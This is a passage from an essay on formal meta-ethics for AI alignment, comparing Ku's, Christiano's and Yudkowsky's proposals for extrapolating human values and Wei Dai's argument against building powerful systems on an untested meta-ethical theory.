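Machines might one day have a claim to be included too. In *Meta-ethics and AI*, Lu (2026) distinguishes the ethics that designers impose on an AI from "AI's own ethics". An AI would have its own if it could derive moral principles, intend to act on them and revise them on reflection. Lu compares this to the difference between Deep Blue, which played chess with an evaluation function that people had designed, and AlphaGo, which developed strategies that human players then studied. A machine that only maximised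 the output of Ku's program would be closer to Deep Blue. If another machine met Lu's conditions, a function defined over adult human brains would leave out its moral views, however good its reasons for them.

The choice of which minds to start from is therefore a value judgement. It would not matter if every plausible starting group would, on reflection, include the same others and give them the same weight, but nobody has shown that they would.

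### How to idealise them

Rosa's case shows how much can depend on the idealisation. If the program scored her unreflective continuation 0.3 instead of 0.1 for meeting her standards, the weighted total would fall from 0.118 to −0.122, and her rational utility function would favour keeping the wallet. No fact about her brain determines how heavily the program should penalise failing to reflect.

In the questions after Ku's summary, a commenter observed that one person's bias may be another person's taste, and that people's distortions are much of what makes them unique. Ku answered that she counts a change as a distortion only if it doesn't come from applying the person's own standards. This avoids imposing one ideal personality on everybody, but the result can be no better than the person's standards. If Fred believed mercy was a weakness and hoped to become more ruthless, the same procedure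 that removed his hatred of Steve might also remove his reluctance to kill Steve.

Ku accepts that standards may differ and doesn't believe in norms that bind all agents, though she expects humans to have a lot in common because they share an evolutionary history. Her program is officially neutral about what people's standards contain, so it would recommend cruelty in a world where everyone's considered standards favoured it.

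The same is true of later proposals related to Christiano's. Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, give the mathematics for a machine that works out how a person would have answered questions nobody actually sent. According to *orthogonal's formal goal alignment theory of change*, the machine would pursue diamonds if the people it consulted wanted as many diamonds as possible.

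Giving someone more time and knowledge involves a value judgement because, as Christiano acknowledged, the conditions of reflection could themselves change the thinker's values. A thinker with apparently infinite computing power would soon realise that the situation was hypothetical, and might then change their mind about how much people in hypothetical situations matter. Whether a designer wants to keep or prevent this change will depend on whether they consider it an insight or a distortion. Ku, Christiano and Yudkowsky prefer different conditions because they disagree about which influences improve a person's judgement.

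### How to combine them

Harsanyi's theorem does not fix the weights in a sum of utilities, so a formal meta-ethics has to specify them or use another rule. Suppose 60 people each prefer one plan by 1 on some agreed scale, and 10 people each prefer another by 8. The first plan wins a vote by 60 to 10, but loses by 60 to 80 if we add up the strengths of the preferences. Yudkowsky would let a strong and settled wish held by 10 per cent of humanity counter a slight and confused wish held by 60 per cent.

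He also wanted the machine to require less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. This is sensible caution, because a powerful machine may be wrong about what people want, but it also favours those who are content with the way things are. If a reform needed 80 per cent support and only 70 per cent of people's extrapolated wishes favoured it, the people it was meant to help would have to keep waiting.

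Yudkowsky changed his mind about building in such rules before he finished the paper. He noticed that if a machine starts out requiring compromise, people will have to compromise to remove that requirement. So he wanted the initial method to let a sufficiently strong agreement replace the rules entirely. But the threshold for agreement is itself a rule for combining wishes, and people who preferred a different threshold could object to it.

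A designer could defend any of these choices. Giving every adult equal weight, for example, prevents the programmers from favouring themselves, which was one of Yudkowsky's aims. That is a good reason, but it is a moral one. By the standard set at the start of this inquiry, the three proposals also draw on human values, since they take them from human brains. The designer does not have to state those values, but must still decide whose to use and what to do with them.

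### Building on a disputed theory

Wei Dai returned to the subject in *Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics* (2025). He objects to building powerful systems that depend on a meta-ethical theory before experts have examined it and broadly agree, though he doesn't mind people inventing such theories. He compares this to cryptography. As an intern at a software company, he had to test a random number generator that a confident colleague had invented, and he quickly found a way to predict its output despite having no experience of such work. Cryptographers see this so often that they advise people never to rely on a cipher they have invented themselves. Dai thinks people are just as overconfident about philosophy, where it is much harder to prove them wrong.

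A design suited to one meta-ethical theory may fail badly under another. If there are objective moral truths, Dai argues, a machine should look for them rather than be aligned with human values. If there are none, a machine built to look for them could be disastrous. Dai takes a third theory, noncognitivism, to imply that people can't be wrong about their values. A machine based on it wouldn't help people correct moral errors, which would also be disastrous if people do make them.

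Dai would like designers to explain why their system would turn out acceptably under every plausible theory. Yudkowsky claimed something close to this, that extrapolated humanity will accept any moral argument compelling enough to persuade every open-minded person who heard it. Christiano's thinker might also discover such an argument, and Ku's program would find it if people's own standards led to it. But a moral truth that no human would ever find convincing would not affect any of the three.

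Critics of Dai's analogy pointed out that a programmer who gives up on her own cipher can use a well-tested one, while philosophers have no well-tested equivalent. Dai agrees. If nobody can find a design that works under all the main theories, or a method of doing philosophy that everyone can accept, he thinks researchers should say so publicly and support a pause in AI development.

A machine with a fixed theory might also be unable to recognise the theory's mistakes. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* argues that someone who interpreted every moral question as a question about maximising utility, or about what people would hypothetically consent to, wouldn't be making moral judgements. A machine that took "right" to mean whatever Ku's program outputs would be in the same position, because it couldn't ask whether the output was right.

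Ku suggests checking whether the theory in the program matches what people mean by "ought", and ideally giving the machine a theory that can correct itself. She adds that a self-correcting theory would reach the right answer only if it was adequate to begin with.
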